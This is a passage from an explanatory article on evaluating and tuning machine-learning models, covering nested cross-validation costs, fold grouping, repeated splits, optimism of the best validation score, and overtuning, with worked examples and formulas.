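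The computing time was manageable. With a single configuration, the whole kidney protocol took 21.9 hours on one RTX A6000 workstation graphics processor, 11.7 hours on one faster A100, and 1.6 hours on eight A100s. If all nine configurations take about equally long, the full protocol needs around eight days on the A6000, more than four days on one A100, or 14 hours on eight. The eight-processor run would cost about $170 to $350 at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume for a high-end chip. Eight A100s were 7.3 times as fast as one. Calle and colleagues report a speed-up more than proportional to the number of A100s, but they measured it against the slower A6000.

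These are small images and standard networks. With larger networks, researchers can sometimes keep the training that takes the most computation outside the loops. In *Standard machine learning approaches outperform deep representation learning on phenotype prediction*, Smith, Walsh and colleagues (2020) trained deep networks once, on about 37,000 unlabelled gene-activity samples, to condense each sample into a shorter list of features. They then used five-fold nested cross-validation only for the simple models that predicted things like tumour stage or survival from those features. Across 50 tasks, the learned features gave no consistent improvement over the gene measurements themselves. For many of the tasks, the networks' training data had included the test samples without their labels, which if anything should have improved the results for the learned features.

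Krstajic and colleagues argue that even one complete run of nested cross-validation is not enough. They repeated it 50 times, with new random folds each time. For a model that classified 79 chemical compounds by whether they cross from the blood into the brain, the estimated error ranged from about 13% to 23%, or from 10 to 18 misclassified compounds, depending on how the data were divided. They also repeated the inner cross-validation 50 times. With ten folds at each level, that makes 500 rounds of tuning with 500 fits per configuration in each, or 250,000 fits for every configuration. Their models were regressions, whereas a fit on the kidney scans took about 14 minutes on the A6000, so the same protocol would take nearly seven years for each configuration.

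### What each fold should hold out

Calle and colleagues ran NACHOS on the same kidney images, dividing them into folds in three ways. The images are slices of three-dimensional scans, 20 to a scan, and neighbouring slices look nearly identical. When they assigned individual images to folds at random, the average accuracy was 1.00. When they kept all the slices of a scan in the same fold, it was 0.97. It fell to 0.84 only when they kept all the images of a kidney in the same fold. They nested the tuning in all three cases, so nesting did not correct the inflated accuracy in the first two.

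The wrong folds also gave the most consistent scores. Accuracy was perfect on every fold of random images, and its standard deviation was 0.01 with folds of whole scans and 0.09 with folds of whole kidneys. Baygin and colleagues warn that repeating a cross-validation with badly grouped folds only produces a stable estimate of the wrong quantity. They advise deciding first what will be new when the model is used, such as an image, a patient or a hospital, and holding that out. They add that a single split by the right unit can be sounder than elaborate folds by the wrong one.

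If only the inner folds were grouped wrongly, the outer test would still measure the pipeline's performance correctly. But the search would favour configurations that are good at recognising kidneys already seen in training, so the pipeline would probably perform worse than it could have.

For the chest X-rays, Calle and colleagues found almost the same accuracy when they grouped images by patient (0.809) as when they did not group them (0.811), because most patients had only one image. Accuracy fell to 0.750 when they held out a whole collection, which came from different hospitals, but with four folds this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.067).

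*Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* (Vieira, Gong and colleagues, 2019) found a larger drop between sites. The study used brain scans of 956 people from five sites to distinguish patients in their first episode of psychosis from healthy volunteers. Within each site, the researchers evaluated four kinds of classifier by nested ten-fold cross-validation. Deep networks achieved the best results, 70.5% at one site and 70.2% at another. At the remaining sites, the same networks scored between 49% and 61%, where chance was 50%. The nested estimates measured performance on new patients at the same site, so they would have been of little use to a hospital elsewhere.

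Some of that drop may come from an optimistic bias that nesting doesn't prevent. Vieira and colleagues had 60 nested scores, from four classifiers, three sets of brain measurements and five sites, and they tested the two highest-scoring models on data from the other sites. Picking the best of many nested scores favours lucky ones, just as picking the best of many validation scores does.

### Tuning by hand

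Calle and colleagues write that most medical deep-learning studies tune by hand, which makes nesting impractical. Even a researcher who repeated the search for every fold could hardly keep the searches independent. By the second fold, they would already know what worked in the first, and some of that knowledge would come from images that are now in the test fold.

Their solution is to automate the search. They report that the best configuration in each fold beat the average of the nine by 7 to 10 points on the X-rays and by 2 to 5 points on the kidney scans. But these gains are measured on the same validation scores used to choose the best configuration, so they include the optimism that the outer loop is meant to remove.

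Even when the search is automated, somebody has to choose the range of learning rates and the list of architectures. The kidney scans came from an earlier study by the same group, and the outer loop would not have corrected for anything the researchers learned from those scans and used to set up the search. Cawley and Talbot's experiment with preliminary tuning suggests that such effects are usually small but nearly always make performance look better than it is.

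A nested score also measures only the performance of networks tuned by the automated search. If an expert would have found a better configuration by hand, the score understates how well the expert's network can perform. A single untouched test set suits such an expert better.

### Which network the score describes

A nested cross-validation score estimates the error of the pipeline, not the error of any single network that a user could install. *Estimating misclassification error* (2012) advises against using cross-validation at all to estimate the error of a particular trained classifier.

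Krstajic and colleagues treat the nested cross-validation score as applying to the chosen model together with the protocol used to choose it. Suppose one team tries three values of a hyperparameter and another tries seventeen, and both end up with the same value and therefore the same model. Their nested scores will generally differ, because the two searches may select different values inside the outer folds. In the NACHOS trials, the search selected a different configuration in each of the four X-ray folds. On the kidney scans, it selected two configurations in four folds each and two others in one fold each.

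Calle and colleagues use a companion program, DACHOS, to produce the network for actual use. It runs the flat procedure on the whole dataset, which takes kn + 1 fits, or 37 for the X-rays and 91 for the kidney scans. They acknowledge that the accuracy of this final network is unknown, but expect it to be higher than the NACHOS average because more data is available for both tuning and training. The X-ray results offer some support for this. In 78% of comparisons, a configuration did better in DACHOS, where it trained on three collections at a time, than in the NACHOS tuning, where it trained on two.

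The DACHOS runs also show what a team would have reported without an outer loop. The winning flat score was 0.75 on the X-rays, the same as the nested estimate, but 0.90 on the kidney scans, where the nested estimate was 0.84. Choosing the best of nine configurations doesn't explain the whole 6-point gap, because all nine averaged 0.87 in the same runs. Chance differences between fits may account for much of the rest. In one case, the two programs trained the same configuration on the same nine kidneys and tested it on the same tenth, but accuracy was 0.88 in one run and 0.71 in the other.

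When Vieira and colleagues tested their networks at other sites, they averaged the predictions of all ten networks from the outer loop instead of refitting a final one. A hospital could use this ensemble without further training, although each prediction would take ten times as much computation as one from a single network. The nested score is the average accuracy of the ten networks working separately, so it would not describe the ensemble exactly either, because ensembles often do better than their individual networks.

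## The case for repeating splits without repeating the tuning

Of the 1,255 fits in the leaf team's nested cross-validation, 1,250 are tuning trials and five produce a network that the team tests, so repeating the tuning takes nearly all the computation. Two proposals avoid this repetition while still using more than one split. Wainer and Cawley drop the outer loop and choose between algorithms by their flat cross-validation scores. Bouthillier and colleagues tune once, then retrain and test the winning configuration many times on new splits.

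### Choosing an algorithm by its flat score

Flat scores are optimistic, but they can still show which algorithm is best if the optimism is about equal for all the candidates.

Wainer and Cawley tested this on 115 public two-class datasets with 12 classification algorithms, including random forests, gradient boosting machines, support vector machines, and a neural network with one hidden layer. They split each dataset in half at random, six times. On the first half, they scored every algorithm with flat 5-fold and nested 5-by-5 cross-validation, and chose the top-scoring algorithm under each procedure. They then trained the two chosen algorithms on the whole first half, using hyperparameters from the flat procedure as a deployed model would, and measured their accuracy on the second half.

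Choosing an algorithm by flat rather than nested cross-validation scores can greatly reduce the number of model fits. For three algorithms with 50 configurations each, choosing by flat scores and training the winner takes 751 fits, compared with 4,016 for choosing by nested scores and then tuning the winner on all the data.

When the candidates were random forests, gradient boosting and a support vector machine, generally the strongest of the 12 algorithms, the two procedures chose the same one 71% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. With all 12 candidates, they agreed 62% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. On the 32 datasets with at least 2,000 examples, agreement rose to 80% with three candidates and 71% with all 12.

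To judge the cases where the choices differed, Wainer and Cawley defined a "threshold of irrelevance". Write aₙ for the algorithm that the nested procedure chose, a_f for the flat procedure's choice, N(a) for an algorithm's nested score, and A(a) for its accuracy on the second half. The threshold for one split is

$$\delta = \min\big(|N(a_n) - A(a_n)|,\; |N(a_f) - A(a_f)|\big).$$

The idea is that if even a nested score differs from the later accuracy by 0.4 points, a 0.2-point gap between two algorithms is too small to matter in practice. The threshold, averaged over the six splits, had a median of 0.41 points across the datasets and a mean of 0.89. The difference in accuracy between the two choices was significantly smaller than the threshold, both for the three strong candidates (p = 0.001) and for all 12 (p < 0.00001).

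This definition is open to question. The largest threshold was 8.06 points, so on that dataset a loss of seven points would have counted as irrelevant, although anyone using the classifier would have noticed it. The averaging also favours the flat procedure, because gains and losses on different splits can cancel, while thresholds are never negative and cannot. Wainer and Cawley reached the same conclusion when they compared gains and thresholds split by split, which removes this cancellation. They also tried skipping the choice and always using random forests. This lost more accuracy than the threshold allowed, so the threshold is not so loose that any method would pass.

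### Few hyperparameters

All 12 algorithms had between one and three hyperparameters, and Wainer and Cawley limit their conclusion to algorithms like these. Their own results show why, because gradient boosting had the third-best average rank by nested scores, behind random forests and one of the support vector machines, but the best by flat scores. This is probably because it had three hyperparameters and the other two had two each, which gave its search more room to fit noise. For this reason, they say their result can help people choose a classifier for a problem but can't support a scientist's claim that one algorithm is better than another.

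They have "less confidence" in the result for deep networks. The number of hyperparameters a team tunes matters more here than the number the network has. Machine-learning researchers typically tune three to five, which is at or just beyond the edge of the tested range. If a team tunes two similar networks over the same hyperparameters with the same number of trials, the flat scores are probably optimistic by similar amounts and should rank the networks fairly well. The risk of misranking is greater if one candidate is a new network with ten tuned hyperparameters, including its architecture, and the other is an older method with one. On the heart-disease data, for example, Cawley and Talbot's flexible classifier had the better cross-validation score but the worse test error.

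Even where flat cross-validation leads to a good choice of configuration, it is little help to a team that barely has enough compute to fit each configuration once, or to a team that needs to report how accurate its network is.

### Tuning once, then retraining

Bouthillier and colleagues compare two ways to estimate how well a pipeline performs. What they call the ideal estimator repeats every step, including the tuning. The one they call biased tunes once and reuses the result, which takes much less compute.

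```
ideal(data, k, T):
    repeat k times:
        draw a new split and new seeds
        tune over T trials
        refit the winner and score it on the test set
    return average of the k test scores

cheap(data, k, T):
    draw one split and tune over T trials
    repeat k times:
        draw a new split and new seeds
        fit the same winner and score it on the test set
    return average of the k test scores
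```

With k repetitions and T tuning trials, the ideal estimator needs roughly k × T fits, while the estimator that tunes only once needs roughly k + T. With 50 trials and five repetitions, the leaf team would need 255 fits for the first and 55 for the second, only four more than for a single split.

Bouthillier and colleagues draw their splits by bootstrapping. They choose training examples at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and they take the test examples from those left out. Unlike k-fold cross-validation, bootstrapping allows any number of repetitions without changing the size of the training set.

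### Why more randomness gives a steadier average

Suppose that each of the k test scores has variance V, and that the average correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variance of their sum is the total of all their variances and covariances. There are k variances of size V and k(k − 1) covariances with an average size of ρV. Dividing the sum by k to get the average divides the variance by k²:

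$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{kV + k(k-1)\rho V}{k^2} = \frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V.$$

The ideal estimator's repetitions share only the dataset. Their scores vary independently around the average for that dataset, so ρ = 0 and the variance is V/k. The estimator that tunes only once uses the same configuration for all k networks, so an unusually good configuration raises all k scores. Increasing k shrinks the first term of the variance, but the second term approaches ρV.

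The same formula can be rearranged as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \rho V + \frac{(1-\rho)V}{k}.$$

Here ρ is the share of the variance that comes from things the repetitions have in common. If a team uses the same split every time, the variance due to the choice of split is part of the first term, and retraining doesn't reduce it. If the team draws a new split for each repetition, that variance moves to the second term and shrinks with more repetitions. Bouthillier and colleagues call this result counter-intuitive, because one might expect extra randomness to make the average less precise.

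For example, suppose the leaf classifier's score varies between complete repetitions with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so V = 1. Suppose also that 0.6 of this variance comes from the split, 0.2 from the training seeds and 0.2 from the tuning. The table gives the standard deviation of the average score, in percentage points, when each tuning run has 50 trials.

| What changes between repetitions | ρ | k = 10 | k = 100 | Fits for k = 10 | Fits for k = 100 |
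|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 60 | 150 |
| Seeds and splits | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 60 | 150 |
| Seeds, splits and tuning | 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 510 | 5,100 |

Ten retrainings with new seeds barely improve on a single run. Drawing a new split for each retraining takes no more fits and nearly halves the standard deviation. Going from 10 retrainings to 100 helps very little, however, because the variation from the single tuning run remains. Repeating the whole procedure five times, including the tuning, would take 255 fits and reduce the variance to 0.2, the lowest value that the estimator with only one tuning run can approach. A team that can run more than 255 fits would do better to repeat the tuning.

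### Which sources of variation matter most

To find out how large these shares really are, Bouthillier and colleagues ran experiments on five tasks.

| Task | Network | Data | Hyperparameters tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects in small images (CIFAR10) | VGG11 | 60,000 images | 4 |
| Label every pixel of a photograph (PascalVOC) | Network built on a pre-trained ResNet18 | 2,913 images | 3 |
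| Tell positive from negative film reviews (SST-2) | Pre-trained BERT | About 68,000 sentences | 3 |
| Decide whether one text implies another (RTE) | Pre-trained BERT | About 2,500 pairs | 3 |
| Predict how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune-system protein (MHC) | Network with one hidden layer | Public binding measurements | 2 |

They trained each network 200 times for every source of variation, changing that source and holding the others fixed. For tuning, they ran 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials with each of three common search methods. Data sampling, meaning which examples went into the training and test sets, caused the most variance. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and the order of the training examples and the choice of hyperparameters each caused about as much as the initial weights. A longer search would probably not have reduced the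 variance from tuning, since in most cases the spread between searches stopped shrinking before 50 trials.

The binomial formula for a finite test set accounts for most of the variance from data sampling in the three classification tasks, so the split mattered so much largely because the test sets were small. On a benchmark with 50,000 test examples, data sampling might no longer be the largest source of variance. The experiments with BERT, a language model, also leave out any variation that different pre-trained copies might add, because every run started from the same copy and only the small classifier on top received new initial weights.

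Bouthillier and colleagues warn that real shares do not add up as neatly as those in the leaf example. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a language model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two had contributed independently, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Each figure is rough because it comes from only five models, but the pattern agrees with earlier findings that a small disturbance from any source is enough to cause most of the variation between runs. A team that already changes the initial weights may therefore gain little by also changing the data order. New splits are different because they also change the test examples.

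### What 100 retrainings are worth

Bouthillier and colleagues then measured the precision of the estimator without repeated tuning, using up to 100 retrainings and repeating the whole procedure 20 times from different starting seeds. They expressed its precision as the number of complete repetitions, tuning included, that would give the same standard error.

When only the initial weights changed, which they describe as the predominant practice, many retrainings were equivalent to at most two complete repetitions, even on the most favourable task. Changing only the data splits raised this to between two and ten, depending on the task. Changing everything except the hyperparameters raised it to between two and 100. The figure of 100 came from the small protein-binding network, where tuning caused relatively little variance.

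One hundred complete repetitions took 1,070 hours of computing, while 100 repetitions of the splits without repeating the tuning took 21 hours, a 51-fold reduction. The precision of the faster estimator varied by task. On the least favourable task, it was no more precise than two complete repetitions, which would have taken about the same time. On the most favourable task, it was as precise as all 100 complete repetitions.

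A team doesn't have to retrain 100 times, though. Since 100 retrainings are worth two complete repetitions, the variance formula gives a correlation of about 0.5. At that correlation, the first ten retrainings are worth 1.8 complete repetitions. The estimator that tunes only once is therefore most attractive when a team has to do the tuning run anyway and adds a modest number of retrainings.

### Deciding whether one method beats another

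Researchers usually want to compare two methods, A and B. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend training both on the same k splits, with the same seeds where possible, and counting how often A scores higher:

$$\hat P(A>B) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[s_i^A > s_i^B\big].$$

The researcher then calculates a 95% confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the k pairs of scores, and concludes that A is better only if the interval meets two conditions. Its lower end must be above 0.5, so that chance is an unlikely explanation. Its upper end must be above 0.75, so that the data are compatible with an advantage large enough to care about. The test's developers chose 0.75 as a convention because it separated noise from typical published improvements on their five tasks.

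If A wins on 21 of 29 splits (72%), the interval is roughly 56% to 89%, and A passes both conditions. If A wins on 17 of 29, the interval is about 41% to 77%, which includes 50%, so the result could be due to chance. If A wins on 174 of 290 (60%), the interval is about 54% to 66%, so A is almost certainly better than B, but not by enough to pass both conditions.

The number 29 comes from a standard sample-size formula. To limit both false positives and false negatives to 5%, the researcher needs

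$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.645 + 1.645}{\sqrt{6}\,(\gamma - 0.5)}\right)^2$$

pairs, where γ is the true probability that A wins. For γ = 0.75 this gives 29 pairs, for 0.6 it gives 181, and for 0.55 it gives 722. If the leaf team tuned each method once over 50 trials, a comparison with 29 pairs would take 158 fits. Tuning afresh for every split would take 2,958.

Bouthillier and colleagues compared this rule with two common ones in simulations based on the variances from their five tasks. A false positive means declaring A better when it has no advantage, and a false negative means missing an advantage when A wins more than 75% of the time.

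| Rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each method | About 10% | About 75% |
| Compare averages of 50 runs, with a fixed threshold | Under 5% | About 90% |
| Probability that A beats B, from 50 pairs | About 5% | About 30% |

Averaging 50 runs misses more real improvements than a single run does because of the threshold. The first two rules accept A only if it leads by about two standard deviations of a single run, a threshold that matches the average improvement in published results. But a method that wins 75% of independent runs leads by only about one standard deviation on average. Averaging 50 runs gives a precise estimate of that lead, which the rule then rejects as too small, while a single run sometimes exceeds the threshold by luck. Bouthillier and colleagues note that a t-test avoids this problem because its threshold depends on the variance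 and the number of runs. The simulations are therefore good evidence against single-run comparisons and fixed thresholds, but not against averaging itself.

The 30% figure holds even with the estimator that tunes each method only once, though Bouthillier and colleagues say they can't guarantee the error rates in that case. If method A's single tuning run was lucky, A will win too many of the paired comparisons.

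### What a single tuning run leaves behind

The luck of a single tuning run may not matter to a team that has already chosen the configuration it will deploy. But it matters to a researcher who claims that a method is better for everyone who tunes it, because other people's tuning runs will select other configurations.

*The FID Lottery* (2026) shows that the best setting can vary even between training runs of the same image generator. Across 25 seeds, retraining changed FID, a standard score for how closely generated images resemble real ones, 3.2 times as much as generating a fresh set of images from the same network. Tuning the guidance strength separately for each run halved the spread between seeds. It also reordered the seeds somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between their scores before and after tuning. Using the same guidance strength for every run would therefore have exaggerated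 how much the tuned generators differ.

Repeating splits without repeating the tuning can also make scores too high, because it draws new test sets from the whole dataset, including examples that helped to choose the configuration. In the leaf example, a random new test set of 2,000 photographs would contain about 400 from the original validation set and 1,200 from the original training set. The retrained network wasn't trained on these photographs, but its hyperparameters were chosen partly using them. The effect is similar to the usually small bias that Cawley and Talbot found when they tuned on all the data before cross-validating. The team could avoid the problem by testing only on photographs that weren't used in the tuning, but it has just 2,000 of those and would be back to one fixed test set.

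This leak is probably harmless with a very large dataset. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compared ten classifiers that identify people who have had a heart attack from their answers to a health survey with 442,067 respondents. They tuned most of the classifiers on one split, with 15 to 30 trials each, then used the same configurations on all five splits. When they applied the models to 430,755 respondents from the following year, the scores fell by at most 0.0016 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so reusing respondents can't have inflated the original scores by much.

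Bin Tareaf and colleagues state that their reported spreads leave out variation from tuning. This omission hardly affects their conclusion that the ten classifiers are about equally good. It would matter for ranking them, because with the two most suspect survey questions removed, all ten average scores were within 0.0045 of each other, and each classifier's score varied by about 0.002 between splits.

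### Small networks and short fits

The 21 hours covered one tuning run and 100 retrainings, so the average fit took less than 13 minutes. VGG11, ResNet18 and BERT are small by the standards of 2026, but even with small networks the number of runs can become a burden when a study compares many settings. In *Empirical Results for Adjusting Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, Bourdin, Legrand and Roche (2025) followed the advice to use several splits when they trained networks to imitate an audio compressor, a device that evens out loudness. They took most of the architecture from an earlier search and trained each of 57 combinations of three training settings on ten random splits. This required 570 fits per dataset, so they ran the experiment only on their two small datasets, with 16 recordings each, and not on the one with 160. They later trained six selected combinations of network and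 settings on the large dataset, again with ten splits.

Other researchers still vary only the random seed. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained three image-recognition networks 50 times on each of three datasets, always with the same training, validation and test images. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 percentage points, so the average of 50 runs has a margin of error below 0.2 points. But that precision applies only to those test images. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error from the test set alone would be 0.8 points.

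New splits don't remove all of that uncertainty either, because they all come from one dataset. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) uses the same variance formula to describe the correlation that arises when splits share examples. There is therefore a limit to how precisely even the ideal estimator can match the results that fresh data would give.

The case for retraining is weakest for the largest networks. If every tuning trial and final fit takes a week, retraining five times after tuning raises the leaf team's computing time only from 51 weeks to 55. The increase is proportionally larger for a company that tunes on small networks and then trains one very large one, because a final fit takes longer than a trial. Bouthillier and colleagues also exclude models that researchers receive ready-made, for example through a paid online service. Researchers can't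 retrain these models, so they can vary only the test data.

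## How far tuning on one validation set misleads

Tuning uses one validation set in a single split and in most other methods that need less compute than nested cross-validation. This can do two kinds of harm, and either can be large while the other is small. The winning configuration's score may be too high, which matters to anyone who reports it, but a fresh test set reveals the inflation. Tuning may also pick a configuration that produces a worse network than another one the team tried, and a fresh test set can't correct that choice.

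### How lucky the winner is

Suppose all 50 of the leaf team's configurations have a true accuracy of 80%. Their validation scores still vary by chance, with a binomial standard error of σ = √(0.8 × 0.2/n), or 1.26 percentage points for n = 1,000 validation examples.

The winner is the luckiest of the 50. To see how lucky that is, take T independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and let Φ(z) be the chance that one draw falls below z. The chance that all T fall below z is Φ(z)ᵀ. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest draw, and its average is

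$$\kappa_T=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,T\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{T-1}\,dz,$$

where φ is the normal density. For 50 draws, κ is 2.25. The winning score is therefore too high by σκ, or 1.26 × 2.25 = 2.8 points. With 50,000 validation examples, σ is only 0.18 points and the winning score is 0.4 points too high. The table gives the optimism in percentage points for other cases.

| Trials | 100 validation examples | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
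|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 12.1 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Increasing the number of trials from 50 to 500 adds only about a third to the optimism, while using ten times as many validation examples cuts it by two-thirds. The size of the validation set therefore matters much more than the exact number of trials, which is often unknown. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* points out that people who informally try different ways of preparing their data, such as different treatments of missing values, are also tuning. They often don't realise this, so they neither report those trials nor allow for them.

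These figures assume that the 50 errors are independent, which is unrealistic. All the configurations face the same validation photographs, and if those happen to be unusually easy, every score goes up. We can split each error into a part that all configurations share and a part of its own, as Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, do for language models that rewrite their own instructions. The shared part averages zero and has no effect on which configuration wins. Only the separate parts produce optimism. If the errors of any two configurations have correlation ρ, then

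$$\text{optimism}=\sigma\,\kappa_T\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

A team can estimate ρ by counting the examples that one network classifies correctly and another does not. For two classifiers with 80% accuracy and independent errors, these would make up 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of examples. Networks trained on the same data tend to misclassify the same photographs, so the share is smaller. If it is only 8% for two of the leaf team's networks, then 1 − ρ = 8/32 = 0.25, and the optimism with 1,000 examples falls by half, from 2.8 points to 1.4.

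### When some configurations really are better

In the example so far, the score was wrong but the choice did no harm. Now let the true accuracies of the 50 configurations vary with a standard deviation of s points, and return to independent errors for simplicity. A validation score is the sum of true quality, with variance s², and luck, with variance σ². The highest score is on average κ√(s² + σ²) above the mean. A share s²/(s² + σ²) of that lead is real and the rest is luck. The best of the 50 configurations has a true lead of κs on average, so the expected accuracy lost by choosing the wrong one is

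$$\text{loss}=\kappa_T\,s\left(1-\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

| Spread of true accuracy (s) | Optimism, 1,000 examples | Accuracy lost, 1,000 examples | Optimism, 50,000 examples | Accuracy lost, 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 points | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 point | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 3 points | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

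Optimism is greatest when the configurations are equally good and the choice between them doesn't matter. The loss from a bad choice is greatest when the true differences are slightly smaller than the noise, and it shrinks as the differences grow and become easier to detect. With 1,000 validation examples, this loss stays below one point in this model, even though the reported score may be nearly three points too high.

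### How often tuning goes backwards

Overtuning, which Cawley and Talbot observed on artificial data, also happens on real data, and Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often. Write λ*ₜ for the configuration with the best validation score after t trials, and test(λ) for the error of configuration λ on new data. Overtuning after t trials is the difference between the current leader's error and the lowest error of any leader so far:

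$$\mathrm{ot}_t=\mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_t)-\min_{t'\le t}\mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_{t'}).$$

Relative overtuning divides this by the most that tuning had gained over the first configuration:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{ot}}_t=\frac{\mathrm{ot}_t}{\mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_1)-\min_{t'\le t}\mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_{t'})}.$$

Suppose the leaf team's first configuration has an error of 20%, a later leader has 15%, and the final winner has 17%. Overtuning is 2 percentage points and relative overtuning is 2/5 = 0.4, so the team has lost 40% of its earlier improvement. If the final winner had an error of 21%, relative overtuning would be 1.2, and the team would have done better to keep its first configuration. Schneider and colleagues call values above 1 severe.

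Overtuning is zero if each new leader is truly better than the last, even if all their validation scores are far too high.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of tuning results that included both validation and test scores. They found no overtuning in about 60% of runs, relative overtuning below 0.1 in about 70%, and severe overtuning in about 10%. These shares exclude the 38.5% of all runs in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, because dividing by such a small gain makes the ratio meaningless. Severe overtuning therefore occurred in at least 6% of all runs. The true figure may be higher, because the excluded runs include any in which the first configuration had a better test score than every later leader. However, test scores are noisy too, so some of the milder cases may be due to chance.

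Overtuning was rare in three collections of neural-network results. FCNet and LCBench cover small networks trained on tabular data, and PD1 covers larger networks trained mostly on images and text. But in two other collections of results on tabular data, TabRepo and one by Nagler and colleagues, more than half the runs showed overtuning, and more than 15% showed severe overtuning.

Neural networks can also overtune. In two of the other collections, they did so more than boosted decision trees on the same kinds of data. The good results in the three deep-learning collections are more likely due to larger validation sets and less erratic performance measures. Classification accuracy was more prone to overtuning there than log loss, which takes into account how confident each prediction was.

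Nagler and colleagues varied dataset size deliberately, so their collection of runs shows its effect most clearly. They ran 500 random trials on samples of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples from ten two-class datasets. Schneider and colleagues fitted regression models to 14,400 of these runs and found that increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 examples cut the odds of any overtuning by about 47%. Replacing a single validation split with five-fold cross-validation cut them by about 25%. The odds rose with the number of trials but levelled off before the search ended.

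Their regression coefficients can also be used to compare the two harms. The table sums the coefficients, in percentage points, for a small neural network tuned for accuracy. Accuracy lost is relative to the best of the 500 configurations tried. The sums are approximate because the models assume that each factor's effect doesn't depend on the other factors.

| Data and tuning protocol | Optimism | Accuracy lost |
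|---|---|---|
| 500 examples, one validation split | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 500 examples, five-fold cross-validation | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 500 examples, five-fold cross-validation repeated five times | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 examples, one validation split | 2.2 | 1.3 |

With 500 examples, a single split leaves 100 for validation. The winning configuration's validation score overstates test performance by 4.8 points, well below the 12.1 expected if the configurations were equally good and their errors independent. Some of the difference comes from retraining the winner on all 500 examples before testing it, which makes the final network better than the one scored on the validation set.

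Cross-validation reduces optimism in the performance estimate more than it improves the choice of configuration. Fitting each configuration 25 times instead of once removes 60% of the optimism but recovers only a third of the accuracy lost by choosing a suboptimal configuration.

### Image classifiers with few labelled images

Most of that evidence comes from tabular data. In *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, Buturović (2026) compared three ways to tune deep image classifiers. The first, a fixed holdout, scores every configuration on the same 20% of the development images. The second, a reshuffled holdout, draws a new random 20% for each configuration. The third is flat five-fold cross-validation.

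The experiment used two medical tasks, detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays and distinguishing malignant or premalignant skin lesions from benign ones. Buturović drew development sets of 100 to 3,000 images and ran 50 trials on each, tuning about ten settings such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and how strongly to distort the training images. The main network was ResNet-18, and a second, the vision transformer ViT-S/16, was tuned only on the X-rays. Both were pretrained to recognise everyday objects. A third task was to sort images from Tiny ImageNet into 200 classes of everyday objects, with 30 trials on each of several sets of 2,000 to 10,000 images.

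After tuning, Buturović retrained the winning configuration on the whole development set and tested it on a large separate set (21,348 images for the X-rays). The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The estimation error is the absolute difference between the winning configuration's validation AUROC and the retrained network's test AUROC. Each number below is an average over 25 paired runs on the X-rays with ResNet-18.

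| Development images | Estimation error: cross-validation minus fixed holdout | Estimation error: cross-validation minus reshuffled holdout | Test AUROC: cross-validation minus fixed holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.116 | −0.150 | +0.051 |
| 300 | −0.030 | −0.080 | +0.012 |
| 1,000 | −0.018 | −0.041 | +0.005 |
| 3,000 | −0.012 | −0.025 | +0.002 |

Cross-validation had the smaller estimation error in all 24 comparisons on the medical data, and 20 of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results for the vision transformer were close to those for ResNet-18, and cross-validation reduced the error relative to the fixed holdout by 0.109 at 100 images and 0.011 at 3,000. On the skin lesions, the reductions were 0.109 and 0.017.

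Some of this error is measurement noise rather than optimism from tuning. With 100 X-rays, the fixed validation set has 20 images, of which about five show pneumonia. If the true AUROC is 0.8, a score from five diseased and fifteen healthy images has a typical error of about 0.1 by a standard approximation, even without any tuning. Cross-validation reduces both this noise and the optimism from choosing the best score, and absolute error doesn't distinguish between them.

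The choice of protocol had little effect on how well the networks themselves performed. With 1,000 or more images, the protocols differed by at most 0.007 on the medical tests. With 100 X-rays, cross-validation produced a ResNet-18 with a test AUROC 0.051 higher than the fixed holdout did, but this difference was not distinguishable from zero in a more cautious analysis that treated only the five development sets as independent samples. On the skin lesions, no difference exceeded 0.009, whatever the number of images.

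On Tiny ImageNet, all three protocols had negligible estimation error, and no two differed by more than 0.003. This is probably because Buturović averaged the AUROC over 200 classes, which cancels much of the noise in the individual classes. The task wasn't too easy, since networks with a high average AUROC still labelled only 41% to 62% of the test images correctly.

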